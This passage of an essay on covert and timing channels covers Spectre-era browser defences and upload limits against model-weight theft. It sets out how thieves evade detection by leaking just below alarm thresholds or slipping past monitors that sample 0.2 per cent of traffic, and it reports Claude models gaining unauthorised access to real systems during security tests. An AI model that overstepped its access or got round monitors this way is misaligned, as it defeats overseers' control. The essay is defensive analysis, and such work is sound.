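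*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) combines delay with a form of elimination for cloud computing. The software that runs the virtual machines replaces the real clocks that a program inside could use with an artificial clock for each machine, which does not depend on what neighbouring machines are doing. Components called mitigators then pace whatever leaves the cloud, to limit what outside observers can learn.

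### Postponed but not prevented

Proctor and Neumann objected to the policy of tolerating slow channels. They argued that delay and noise only deny malicious users the quick answers that legitimate users get. In their example, a channel appears to carry one bit per second but is so noisy that it delivers only a millionth of a bit of usable information per second. A malicious user could still use it to learn the answer to a secret yes-or-no question in almost twelve days.

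Their second example is a channel that delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, with a quarter of the bits wrong. An attacker who requests the same bit repeatedly and takes the more common answer can be 99 per cent sure of it after about five hours. In both cases, they write, compromise is "postponed but not prevented".

Proctor and Neumann also questioned why developers leave timing channels in place. Developers often find a channel too hard to eliminate without making the system impractical, and then act as if it must also be too hard to exploit. Proctor and Neumann consider this reasoning so clearly fallacious that nobody states it openly. An attacker needs only one working channel and does not have to keep the rest of the system usable.

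The objection is strongest for short secrets. At a millionth of a bit per second, a 256-bit key would take about eight years to leak, and a one-megabyte file would take about 250,000 years. An attacker who needs only one sentence of the file would need much less time.

Proctor and Neumann accept slow channels in two situations. In the first, all the secrets are short-lived, as with tactical military data that will no longer be classified by the time it leaks. But if a single yes-or-no answer could compromise the system, that answer must stop being secret within a split second, or every channel must be extremely slow.

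The second is when the owner can put a price on all the data. A channel is then tolerable if exploiting it would cost an attacker more than the data is worth, or if removing it would cost the owner too much. Suppose each stolen customer record is a kilobyte and sells for a dollar. A channel at 0.1 bits per second would earn a thief about a dollar a day, which is unlikely to pay for writing and planting a Trojan horse. Proctor and Neumann call pricing national security data "foolish and perhaps illegal".

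In both exceptions the defender has to know something about the data that the Orange Book thresholds leave out, either how long it stays secret or what it is worth. Proctor and Neumann do not accept a low rate as sufficient by itself. (They also tolerate channels of any speed where nobody would exploit them, for instance where every user has clearance for all the data.)

Moskowitz and Kang argued instead that many practical high-security systems can never eliminate such channels entirely, because the systems also have to be reliable. In one of their examples, a low-level program asks a high-level payroll program to pay the staff and then resets the record of hours worked. If the payroll program confirms that it has finished, it can signal to the low-level program through the timing of the confirmation.

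Other researchers had proposed a version without this channel. It blocks every reply from the payroll program and keeps old copies of the hours, so the program can still read them after the reset. But the low-level program then gets no confirmation that its request arrived. Storage is also limited, so the system eventually has to delete old copies with no way to check whether the payroll program has read them, and hours could be lost before anyone has paid for them.

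Proctor and Neumann had conceded much of this. It seemed to them that a practical multilevel system could not offer reliable upward messages without covert channels, and that a general-purpose processor shared between levels was "doomed" to have some. They concluded that designers should give up both features, let high-level copies lag behind the originals and run each level on its own processor. So the disagreement was largely about which functions users could do without.

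Later work on operating-system kernels, the core programs that control a computer's resources, narrowed the problem to timing channels. Cock, Ge and colleagues reported that designers could now provably eliminate storage channels in well-designed kernels. Formal analysis could not yet handle timing channels, so the researchers measured them on real hardware and tested how much various defences reduced their bandwidth.

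## Separation, and why isolated systems still leak

Proctor and Neumann wanted designers to remove covert channels instead of slowing them down. To check that a channel is gone, a designer needs an exact definition of "gone". The usual one is noninterference, which Millen called pessimistic. It requires that what Low sees not depend on what High does. A system fails if Low can ever tell apart two runs in which Low does the same things and High does different things.

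A two-line program shows the idea:

```
a = x + 1
b = x + y
```

Low supplies x and sees a, while High supplies y and sees b. Low sees x + 1 whatever number High picks, so the program satisfies noninterference, even though High learns something about x. If the first line were a = x + y, Low could subtract x to get y.

Even a program that leaks one bit in a century fails the definition. The definition depends on a list of what Low can see. If the list includes the value of a but not when it appears, a program that waits an hour whenever y is odd still passes.

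Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, explains why noninterference is difficult to use in practice. It applies to abstract machines, so to use it on a real system, an analyst has to prove that every change of state respects it and choose a suitable description of what each user can view. If the description is poor, the analysis reports channels that don't exist.

### Fixed shares and separate processors

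The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to give each level a fixed share of every resource, as in Gligor's example of the memory pool. Proctor and Neumann call this static allocation. For processor time, the designer gives each level its own slots in a repeating schedule. Low's slots stay the same length whether or not High is busy, so High can't signal by keeping the processor busy. But if High has nothing to run, the processor sits idle during High's slots even when Low has work waiting.

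A designer might try to avoid this waste by sharing a processor so large that it never runs out of time. Proctor and Neumann say this would remove the channel, but that fixed slots would usually work equally well on the same processor.

They offer two less wasteful strategies. In delayed allocation, High may borrow what Low isn't using, as long as Low can always get it back. Taking a resource back from High takes time, so the system makes Low wait just as long even when the resource was free. This delay closes the channel because its length doesn't depend on High. In manual allocation, the shares change only in response to events that a Trojan horse can't fake, such as a person logging in over a protected connection.

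The most thorough separation gives each security level its own computer, with no connection to the others. Such a system has no covert channels between levels, but people have to retype data or carry disks from one machine to another. Proctor and Neumann warned that these procedures could become complicated enough to cause frequent accidental leaks. They preferred to give each level its own processors and let the levels share only specially designed disk drives and network interfaces. According to Millen, nobody built this design. He suspected that no sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

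### Constant-time code

Separation doesn't help a program that has to use a secret while answering strangers, such as a web server that holds a private key. Programmers can instead write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. A program that checks a password guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake runs slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right, so an attacker can time it to work out the password piece by piece. A constant-time version always compares every character.

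In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Chothia and colleagues reproduced an attack on an old version of the encryption program GnuPG. The program performed one operation at intervals that were long for each 1 in the secret key and short for each 0. A second program on the same computer could detect those intervals through the processor's cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. Constant-time cryptographic code must therefore keep its total running time, its sequence of operations and the memory locations it uses independent of the key.

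This is noninterference with time included in what Low can observe. It protects only programs written this way, so it cannot confine a borrowed program that leaks on purpose.

### Time protection in seL4

The main purpose of *Time Protection* was to make the operating system close timing channels for every program, including hostile ones. Ge and colleagues worked on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it has no storage channels. They sorted programs into security domains, groups that must not leak to one another, and changed the kernel in four ways:

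- It divides the larger caches so that each domain has its own part.
- It clears the small caches and similar records inside a processor core each time it switches domains.
- It makes every switch last as long as the slowest possible one, because the time needed for clearing depends on what the last program did.
- It gives each domain its own copy of the kernel and its own interrupts (signals from devices that demand attention).

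Each domain needs its own kernel because a shared kernel is a channel between domains. In one test, the sender made different requests to the kernel and the receiver watched the effect on the cache. The sender could pass 395 bits per second this way, even after the researchers had separated everything except the kernel. With separate kernels, the estimated leak fell from 0.79 bits to 0.0006 bits per attempt.

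Ge and colleagues treat any leak below a thousandth of a bit per attempt as closed or negligible. But the sender could make an attempt every two milliseconds, so a measured leak of 0.0006 bits per attempt comes to about 0.3 bits per second. That is three times the Orange Book's threshold for auditing, and enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes. Some of the 0.0006 bits may be measurement error, although the researchers attributed only 0.0001 bits to chance in their own test.

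One channel, through the second-level cache on an Intel processor, clearly stayed open, though the leak fell from 2.7 bits to 0.05 bits per attempt. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, which fetches data a program will probably need next, because turning it off reduced the leak to about 0.006 bits. Clearing all the caches at every switch also closed the channel, but made each switch take about nine times as long.

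The protections had little effect on performance. Dividing the caches slowed most of the test programs by less than 2 per cent on the Intel processor and less than 1 per cent on an Arm processor. The largest slowdown was 6.5 per cent, for a program that needed a lot of cache and got only half of it. With all the protections on and a hostile program sharing the core, the largest slowdown was 5.5 per cent. Some programs ran faster, because the hostile program could no longer push their data out of the cache. Passing messages between programs took 13 to 15 per cent longer on the Arm processor.

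These results don't cover leaks through the memory bus, which Hu had tried to slow with fuzzy time. To confine a program that leaks on purpose, Ge and colleagues assume that only one domain runs at a time, so no other domain uses the bus while the program runs.

Closing some of the remaining channels depends on chip designers. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that existing processors lacked the mechanisms an operating system needs to remove these channels completely, even under the strictest separation policy. Engineers have added a suitable mechanism to an open-source processor core without reducing its performance. This makes full protection feasible for channels within a core.

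### Browsers after Spectre

Ge and colleagues note that a defender could also prevent timing channels by denying attackers any access to real time, but they consider this infeasible outside very constrained settings. Browser makers had recently tried a weaker version.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a class of attacks called Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. A processor that guesses wrong discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and a program can detect them by measuring time. The original paper, *Spectre Attacks* (2018), describes practical attacks that could read any memory in the victim's process. (A process is a running program with its own area of memory.)

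Browsers were exposed because they run code from every site a user visits, and they often ran several sites in one process. A hostile page could read a password from a bank's page in the same process.

The browser makers responded within days by making clocks coarser. Mozilla's *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018) announced that Firefox would report time only to the nearest 20 microseconds, and called this a "partial, short-term" measure. WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, rounded time to one millisecond. Microsoft's browsers would go from 5 to 20 microseconds and add up to 20 more of random variation, according to a statement that Rejhon quotes on Mozilla's bug tracker. All three also switched off a memory-sharing feature that pages could use as a precise clock, and Chromium's *Mitigating Side-Channel Attacks* records that Chrome did the same on 5 January.

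*Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* had already provided evidence that this would not be enough. It compared ways of measuring time in the major browsers and found some that were orders of magnitude finer than the official clocks. It also warned that quick fixes could create "a false sense of security".

The team behind V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, came to a similar conclusion after a long attempt to fix the problem in software. In *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), they leaked more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript using only a coarse clock. One defence meant to block the unwanted guessing itself made a standard JavaScript benchmark take 2.8 times as long, and it covered only one variant of the attack. They knew of no software defence that covered every variant.

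Google security engineers Röttger and Janc (2021) published leak rates for three versions of a demonstration attack. The times in the table follow from those rates, assuming the attacker already knows where in memory to look.

| Clock the attack used | Leak rate, bytes per second | Time to read a 256-bit key | Time to read one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise to 5 microseconds | 8,000 | 0.004 seconds | 2 minutes |
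| No high-precision clock (main version) | 1,000 | 0.03 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1 millisecond or coarser | 60 | Half a second | 4.6 hours |

The slowest version ran at less than a hundredth of the fastest version's rate. The comparison is rough, because the versions differed in other ways and the fastest was less stable. Even so, a reduction of that size would hinder an attacker who had to search a lot of memory during a short visit to a page. It would not protect a key or password in a known location, which the attacker could still read in about half a second.

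Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* explains why the developers of Chrome's open-source base expected little long-term value from coarser or noisier clocks. A browser contains so many explicit and implicit clocks that listing them is difficult, and developers cannot always blur a clock enough to stop an attack without breaking legitimate websites. The designers of fuzzy time could delay every event that might serve as a clock, but a browser has to provide accurate timing for games and video players.

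Chrome's main defence was therefore Site Isolation, which puts each site in its own process, so an advertisement from another site runs in a separate process from the page that contains it. Reis (2018) announced in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that it was on for 99 per cent of desktop users. Site Isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13 per cent.

Firefox followed more slowly, and as of April 2021 it spread all ordinary sites across eight processes, so a bank's site and an attacker's site could still share one. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) describes the earlier fixes as temporary and process separation as the only adequate protection for memory.

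Site Isolation keeps sensitive data out of the memory that an attacker can read, as Röttger and Janc explain, but it doesn't stop Spectre itself. A malicious page can still read its own process's memory as fast as before, though that memory no longer contains data such as a user's bank password. The separation is incomplete because Chrome treats all subdomains of a site as the same site, so a malicious page on one subdomain can share a process with a legitimate page on another. Pages can also load images and some other files from other sites into their own process.

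Coarse clocks remain in use as a second line of defence, to slow attackers down where the browser can't guarantee separation. Google's *Aligning timers with cross origin isolation restrictions* says that Chrome 91 changed its clock resolution on desktop computers from 5 microseconds to 100. A site can get 5 microseconds back by opting into stricter isolation, which prevents its pages from loading other sites' files without permission. Google reasons that attacks can work with coarse clocks but go faster with fine ones.

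Browser makers still disagree about how coarse their clocks need to be. On WebKit's developer mailing list, Niwa (2021) rejected a move from one-millisecond to 100-microsecond precision. WebKit's own research had found 100 microseconds too precise to stop Spectre. WebKit had already made its clocks coarser before 2018 because of other timing attacks, so separating sites would not have removed every reason for coarse clocks.

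The current draft standard for browser clocks, W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2026), limits clock resolution to 100 microseconds by default and 5 microseconds for isolated pages, and lets browsers choose coarser limits. It calls preventing such timing attacks entirely "practically impossible", because either every operation would have to be constant-time with respect to every secret, or web applications would have to run without any clock.

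Services that lack the resources to run a separate process for each customer face the same problem. Cloudflare Workers runs customers' programs on shared servers and can put several in one process. Cloudflare reported that researchers had leaked up to 12 bits per second from the live service, with 99 per cent accuracy, by exploiting a limitation in its isolation system. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds. The company has since strengthened its isolation and found no sign that anyone else had used the attack.

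### Channels outside the model

A proof of elimination covers only the channels in its model. Early in his career, Millen proved that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules about who may read and write which data. The kernel's designer then explained how a high-level program could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model didn't include using up the quota as a way to send information.

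The same is true of seL4. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the kernel's original verification does not model time, so it supports no claim about timing channels. Ge and colleagues note that even for storage channels, the proof covers only the parts of the machine's state that the kernel touches. A processor may contain other state that the kernel's designers don't know about.

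Constant-time code depends on assumptions about the processor and the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. A programmer can ensure that the source code takes no shortcuts based on the key, but an instruction may still take longer for some numbers than for others. *Spectre Attacks* argues that speculative execution violates the assumptions behind existing defences against timing attacks, because the processor may briefly run steps that a correct run of the program would never reach. The compiler can also undo a programmer's work. Mcilroy and colleagues report that a V8 engineer unwittingly removed some of the team's own protections against Spectre by adding an optimisation.

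Site Isolation assumes that the operating system and hardware keep processes apart. *Spectre Attacks* lists process separation among the protections that speculative execution undermines. Chromium's threat model excludes attacks between processes, because a browser can do nothing if the platform fails to enforce the boundary.

Disconnecting a machine from every network, known as air-gapping, removes the channels that run through cables and wireless links, but the machine still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. Mcilroy and colleagues list attacks that recovered secrets from electromagnetic emissions, power consumption and sound. A hostile program inside the machine can produce such signals on purpose. The receiver usually has to be close by and the rates are usually low, but a low rate is enough to leak something as short as a key. At an assumed one bit per minute, a 256-bit key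 would take a little over four hours to leak, and a terabyte of model weights about 15 million years.

Virtual machines have the same weakness, because they share physical hardware. *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* describes using the computer's memory chips to get data out of a virtual machine that had no network interface.

### Using both

Elimination therefore holds for the channels that an analyst has named, on hardware that behaves as the analyst assumed. For those channels it protects even a single bit, for as long as the secret matters. A limit on a physical link needs no such list, because it holds however the attacker encodes the data. (The limit has to cover the whole signal, since a program that only counts bytes would miss information in the timing of the packets.)

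Separation and bandwidth limits can each protect data that the other cannot. Suppose a company has to protect a 256-bit signing key and a terabyte of weights. The key is too small for any practical bandwidth limit to protect, but the company can keep it in a separate device that produces signatures and never releases the key. The weights have to stay on machines that answer customers, and the company cannot realistically list every way of hiding data in an answer. A bandwidth limit on the link out of those machines restricts the total data that can leave, however it is hidden.

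Neither measure covers an unlisted slow channel that bypasses the link. The weights are probably safe from it because of their size, but the key is not. To protect the key, the company has to keep looking for missed channels and replace it often enough that a slow leak doesn't have time to finish.

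## When delay counts as protection

A burglar can open any safe with enough time and the right tools. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American testing company, therefore rates safes by how long an intruder would need to break in, as *Where in the World is Winn Schwartau?* (2005) points out. A safe that resists tools for 30 minutes gives good protection if a guard can arrive in ten, but almost none in a building that stands empty all weekend.

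A limit on a channel works in the same way. It determines how long a theft will take, and the delay protects the asset only if at least one of these things happens in the meantime:

- Somebody detects the attack and stops it.
- The secret expires, or the defender replaces it.
- The attack costs more than the prize is worth, so the attacker gives up or never starts.
- The defender uses the time to build a stronger defence.

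### The protection-time rule

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, gave security staff a rule for checking whether they have time to stop an attack:

P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the attacker needs to succeed. D is the detection time, from the start of the attack until somebody notices it. R is the reaction time, from then until the attack stops. Peer to Peer (2025), a legal technology magazine, gives the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who take another five to respond, so the vault has to resist for more than seven minutes.

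The same calculation applies to the 100-megabyte fine-tuning adapter, which takes about nine days to steal at 1,000 bits per second. If the company that owns it checks its traffic logs once a week and needs a day to cut off an intruder, detection and reaction take at most eight days, so the adapter passes the test. If the company checks the logs only every two weeks, with the same limit on the channel, detection and reaction can take 15 days, and the thief may have the whole file almost six days before the company acts.

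Delay helps responders only if it comes after detection. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook on building security, counts delay from when a sensor first detects the intruder, so a fence outside the sensors' range adds nothing. The barriers after that point should take as long to get through as the guards take to arrive.

Schwartau assumed that P was zero for computer networks, because nobody could say how long a firewall or a password would keep an attacker out. That leaves D + R, which he called the exposure time. In his example, a network detects an attack in ten seconds, and staff need nine minutes to get the message, reach a computer and fix the problem. The company has to ask how much damage an intruder could do in nine minutes and ten seconds.

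A bandwidth limit makes P measurable for a large file, however skilled the attacker is. This works only when the harm requires a lot of data to leave, because P is still zero if the harm starts with the first message.

Reaction time also depends on when an attack happens. In February 2014, a hijacked airliner landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss military escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. Schwartau mentions cases where notifying the right person alone took 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday. A defender who relies on the rule should assume the slowest plausible reaction time, since an attacker can choose when to start.

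### Weeks to notice, minutes to react

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the incident that August.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the path stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosures, gives the same figures.

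Anthropic took two weeks to notice the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, 224 times as long as the 90 minutes it took to react. Noticing twice as fast would have shortened that access by a week, while reacting twice as fast would have shortened it by 45 minutes.

The contractors did not take model weights or customer data. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. But the contractors gained use of the model with their first request, so a limit on outgoing data would not have helped.

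METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a similar experience. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its API keys from a researcher's machine and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, or roughly $29,000 a day. METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and their dashboard did not show everyone which requests had exceeded the rate limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to attract attention and no spending cap. In practice, $29,000 a day was too little to raise an alarm, though nobody had chosen to set the threshold that high.

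Detection took even longer after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office says the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party.

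To show that it can stop an attack in time, a defender needs records of its detection and reaction times, including at night and on weekends. It also needs evidence that the staff on duty may act without waiting for permission, because stopping an attack can be disruptive. When METR learned in May 2026 that attackers were targeting it, it turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. Schwartau advises managers to agree in advance on how to react to each kind of alarm, having seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

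### Staying below the alarm

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide the theft of model weights into three regimes:

- **Fast theft** finishes before people can intervene. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers might take a ten-thousandth of the file from each.
- **Intermediate theft** takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to detect it and perhaps stop it.
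- **Slow theft** takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable when the thief has the whole file.

The protection-time rule is most useful for theft at intermediate speeds. Only automatic controls can act in time against fast theft, and theft that is slow enough may do little harm even if nobody notices it.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker facing any detector can either go fast and get caught or stay at a rate the detector misses. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold will stay just below it, so D is unlimited and no value of P satisfies the rule.

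Suppose the link out of a data centre carries at most 100 million bits per second, and an alarm sounds when unexplained traffic exceeds one million. Stealing a terabyte of weights at the full rate takes about 22 hours, which may be long enough for staff to respond. Stealing them at just below the alarm threshold takes about 93 days, but nobody responds because the alarm doesn't sound. If the weights stay valuable for two years, the thief still has about 21 months to use them.

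A limit therefore has to pass two tests:

size ÷ maximum rate > detection time + reaction time

size ÷ undetected rate > useful life

In the example, the limit could pass the first test but would fail the second. To pass both, the company would have to detect any leak above about 127,000 bits per second. The Orange Book's audit threshold of 0.1 bits per second has the same problem, because a program can leak at slightly below that rate indefinitely.

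Rinberg and colleagues designed a detector that checks a model's outputs to limit how fast an attacker can take data out undetected. They estimate that it would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The estimate assumes that the attacker evades the detector, so the defender can't expect the detector to raise an alarm during that time. The delay protects the weights only if something else reveals the theft or the model is out of date by the time the theft is complete. A model with a useful life of two years would not be out of date after 200 days.

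An attacker who does little can also escape monitors that check only a sample of activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors examine only 0.2 per cent of one category of its internal AI traffic. If the sampling is random, an intruder could make about 350 requests in that category before there was an even chance that a monitor had examined any of them. The monitor would still have to recognise the request as suspicious.

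### Protection without an alarm

Replacing a secret on a schedule works even if nobody has noticed a leak. The defender needs records that each replacement happened on time, a test showing that the old secret no longer works, and a way to make sure the attacker can't read the new one. The attackers who stole METR's API key had added a login key of their own to the researcher's machine, so replacing only the API key might have achieved nothing. METR shut the machine down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It later shortened the lifetimes of its credentials.

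The owner of model weights has less control over when they stop being valuable to a thief, because that depends on how quickly better models appear elsewhere. The best evidence of when that will happen is how long the company's earlier models stayed worth stealing. A planned release date for the next model is weak evidence if the old one would still be useful to a criminal.

It is harder to show that a slow channel makes an attack too expensive. Delay raises an attacker's costs only if the attacker has to pay for the extra time, for example by employing people to maintain access. A hidden program that leaks a few bits per second costs very little to leave running. To claim that an attack isn't worth the cost, a defender has to estimate what the data would sell for and what the cheapest workable attack would cost. The defender also has to exclude attackers who do not care about profit, such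 as intelligence agencies.

If someone could reliably hijack Anthropic's AI agents by planting instructions in material they read, criminals would have a strong incentive to do so for free computing power. Anthropic knows of no significant operation of this kind that has succeeded, and it takes this as some evidence that the attack is difficult. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on somebody noticing such an operation, and free use of a model through METR's stolen key went unnoticed for weeks.

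The incentive to steal model weights can also grow while the bandwidth limit stays the same. Anthropic expects it to grow as the company closes easier ways of using its models without safeguards.

A defender can also use a delay to prepare a better defence, as browser makers did when they relied on coarser clocks until they could isolate sites from one another. Relying on such a delay requires a plan with dates and enough staff to carry it out, not just a general intention to improve security, and the new defence has to arrive before an attacker could finish.

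Anthropic tried to gain time by withholding its Mythos models from general release while it worked with others to secure critical software. The Next Web reported that this project, Glasswing, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. A better measure of the protection gained would be how many of those flaws the software's owners fixed before attackers had comparable models.

### Faster attacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence and lowering their costs. The agency emphasised that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

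Earlier that month, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, explains that experts had at that point seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had said that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

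The NCSC issued another warning on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says that the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

Faster attackers weaken some kinds of delay more than others. AI can shorten the time an intruder needs to find a flaw and break in, so a defender can no longer rely on that work taking weeks. It can't push a terabyte through a link faster than the link's fixed maximum rate, although it may help an intruder find a route around the link. As attacks get cheaper, their cost is also less likely to deter anyone. Defenders may react more slowly too, if the same staff have to deal with several attacks at once.

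Defenders can also use AI to work faster. Horne said it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

### Testing the response window

The protection-time rule is only as precise as its values for D and R, which defenders often assume without testing. A company can calculate from its bandwidth limit that a theft would take three days, then assert that its staff would notice within one. The incidents at Anthropic and METR give good reason to doubt such assertions. They may even make detection look better than it is, because attacks that nobody has found have no recorded detection time.

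Drills and red-team exercises, in which friendly experts play the attacker, can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Without warning the staff on duty, a company could have a team copy out a harmless file as large as its model weights and time how long the staff take to notice and cut the connection. Schwartau recommends measuring detection and reaction before choosing any protective product.

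AI developers have begun to test parts of this. In February and March 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. thezvi adds that Anthropic already knew of worse ones. Such an exercise can show where an attacker might avoid detection, but it does not by itself establish the detection time used in the rule.

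A few successful drills are only weak evidence that staff will stop a real attack in time. Even if they succeed in all of 20 independent drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The drills also have to include slow attacks designed to stay below the alarm threshold, or they will measure only how well the company responds to intruders who trigger the alarm.

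Schwartau set protection time to zero when nobody had measured it. By the same reasoning, a defender who has never tested detection should assume it takes forever. In that case, a bandwidth limit can still protect a secret that expires soon enough, but the defender can't count on anyone stopping the theft.

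## Upload limits for model weights

A bandwidth limit protects an asset best when the asset is very large and legitimate users need to send out very little. Model weights may come closer to this than almost anything else a company keeps secret. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with Roger on the rewording defence, made the case for limiting uploads in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

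Emails and source code are small enough to be stolen unnoticed in ordinary traffic, but the weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more. Customers mostly receive text, so a developer could set a cap on the data leaving the model's servers that is high enough for customers' answers but too low for the weights. The cap would hold even if an intruder controlled all of those servers, provided the intruder could not also change the cable or the device that enforces the cap.

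Greenblatt thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that limiting uploads could be a cheap and strong guarantee that thieves would have to defeat the data centre's physical security, for instance by carrying out a drive. He thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that limiting uploads and compressing the model's output would be a useful layer of defence even without a guarantee. He said these were guesses. He is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post.

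### Why lifetime output might be small

The strongest form of the guarantee requires a model to send out less data over its whole working life than its weights contain. Greenblatt's argument that this is possible starts from the Chinchilla scaling laws. They estimate that the best ratio of training text to model size is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights).

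He then argued that a company's best model would probably process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. If a company expected heavier use, it would make more sense to spend more on training a better model. In addition, most of the tokens a model processes are in prompts, which never need to leave the data centre because the customer already has them.

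Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has one terabyte of weights. It trains on 20 trillion tokens and later processes the same number for customers. If a tenth of the customer tokens are output, the model writes two trillion tokens, or about 4 TB at two bytes each. Compressing this text to less than a quarter of its size would make it smaller than the weights. But if customers use the model a hundred times as much, the output is 400 TB and would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 400.

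The argument is weaker for cheaper models that serve huge numbers of people. Developers make these models small and train them on more text than is Chinchilla-optimal for their size, because a small model costs less to run. Stolen weights are then easier to hide in outgoing traffic, since the file is smaller and there is more traffic.

### Current traffic

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) estimates that the text OpenAI produces in a day and the weights of a leading model each take up about a terabyte. An upload limit high enough to let all the text out would therefore also let the weights out in about a day.

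One step in this estimate is wrong. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token, that is 2 TB, but Rinberg and colleagues give 500 GB. They then assume that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With the error corrected, the estimate becomes 4 TB a day, enough to carry the weights out in six hours. Output is probably less than half of the tokens, though. A commenter on the post used OpenRouter's figures to put the share at a tenth, which lowers the corrected estimate to 0.8 TB a day.

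The same reader made a separate estimate from Google's traffic, which had reached about a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, Google was sending out about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB from each data centre if it had ten. Its traffic had doubled in two months, and eight more months at that pace would multiply it by 16. The reader based the size of the weights on Elon Musk's figure of three trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which comes to 1.5 to 3 TB.

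The reader concluded that a data centre might send out 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that a model's weights might also take up 1 to 10 TB. On these figures, an attacker with access to only one data centre would need between 2.4 hours and ten days to send out the weights.

On these figures, the strong guarantee looks doubtful for a company's whole output, but it might be possible for one expensive model with moderate use if text compresses well enough. A company that sends out 1 TB a day sends out 365 TB a year, 365 times the size of a one-terabyte model. If text compressed a hundredfold, as Greenblatt hoped it might, 3.65 TB would remain. But his argument covered only a company's best model. If that model writes a tenth of the text, as he assumed for GPT-4, the same compression would reduce its yearly output to about 0.37 TB, well below the size of the weights.

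Greenblatt also tried the calculation on GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2024. He assumed that the weights took up 100 TB and that the model wrote a short book for every person on Earth. If the text could be compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, as he hoped, all the books would fit into 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

His forecast of traffic looks reasonable so far. He expected GPT-6 to generate about 200 trillion tokens in six months. According to the reader's figures, OpenAI was already processing 8.64 trillion tokens a day for developers in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of those were output, its models together were generating about 160 trillion tokens every six months. The assumed size of the weights looks much too high, since the reader's highest estimate for a leading model is 10 TB. At 10 TB, the weights would take up the same space as the compressed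 books.

### Compressing the answers

A developer can lower the upload limit without turning customers away if each answer requires less data to be sent. Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the strong model's weights and has capped uploads, while the outer one communicates with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate, such as GPT-4 when the strong model is GPT-5.

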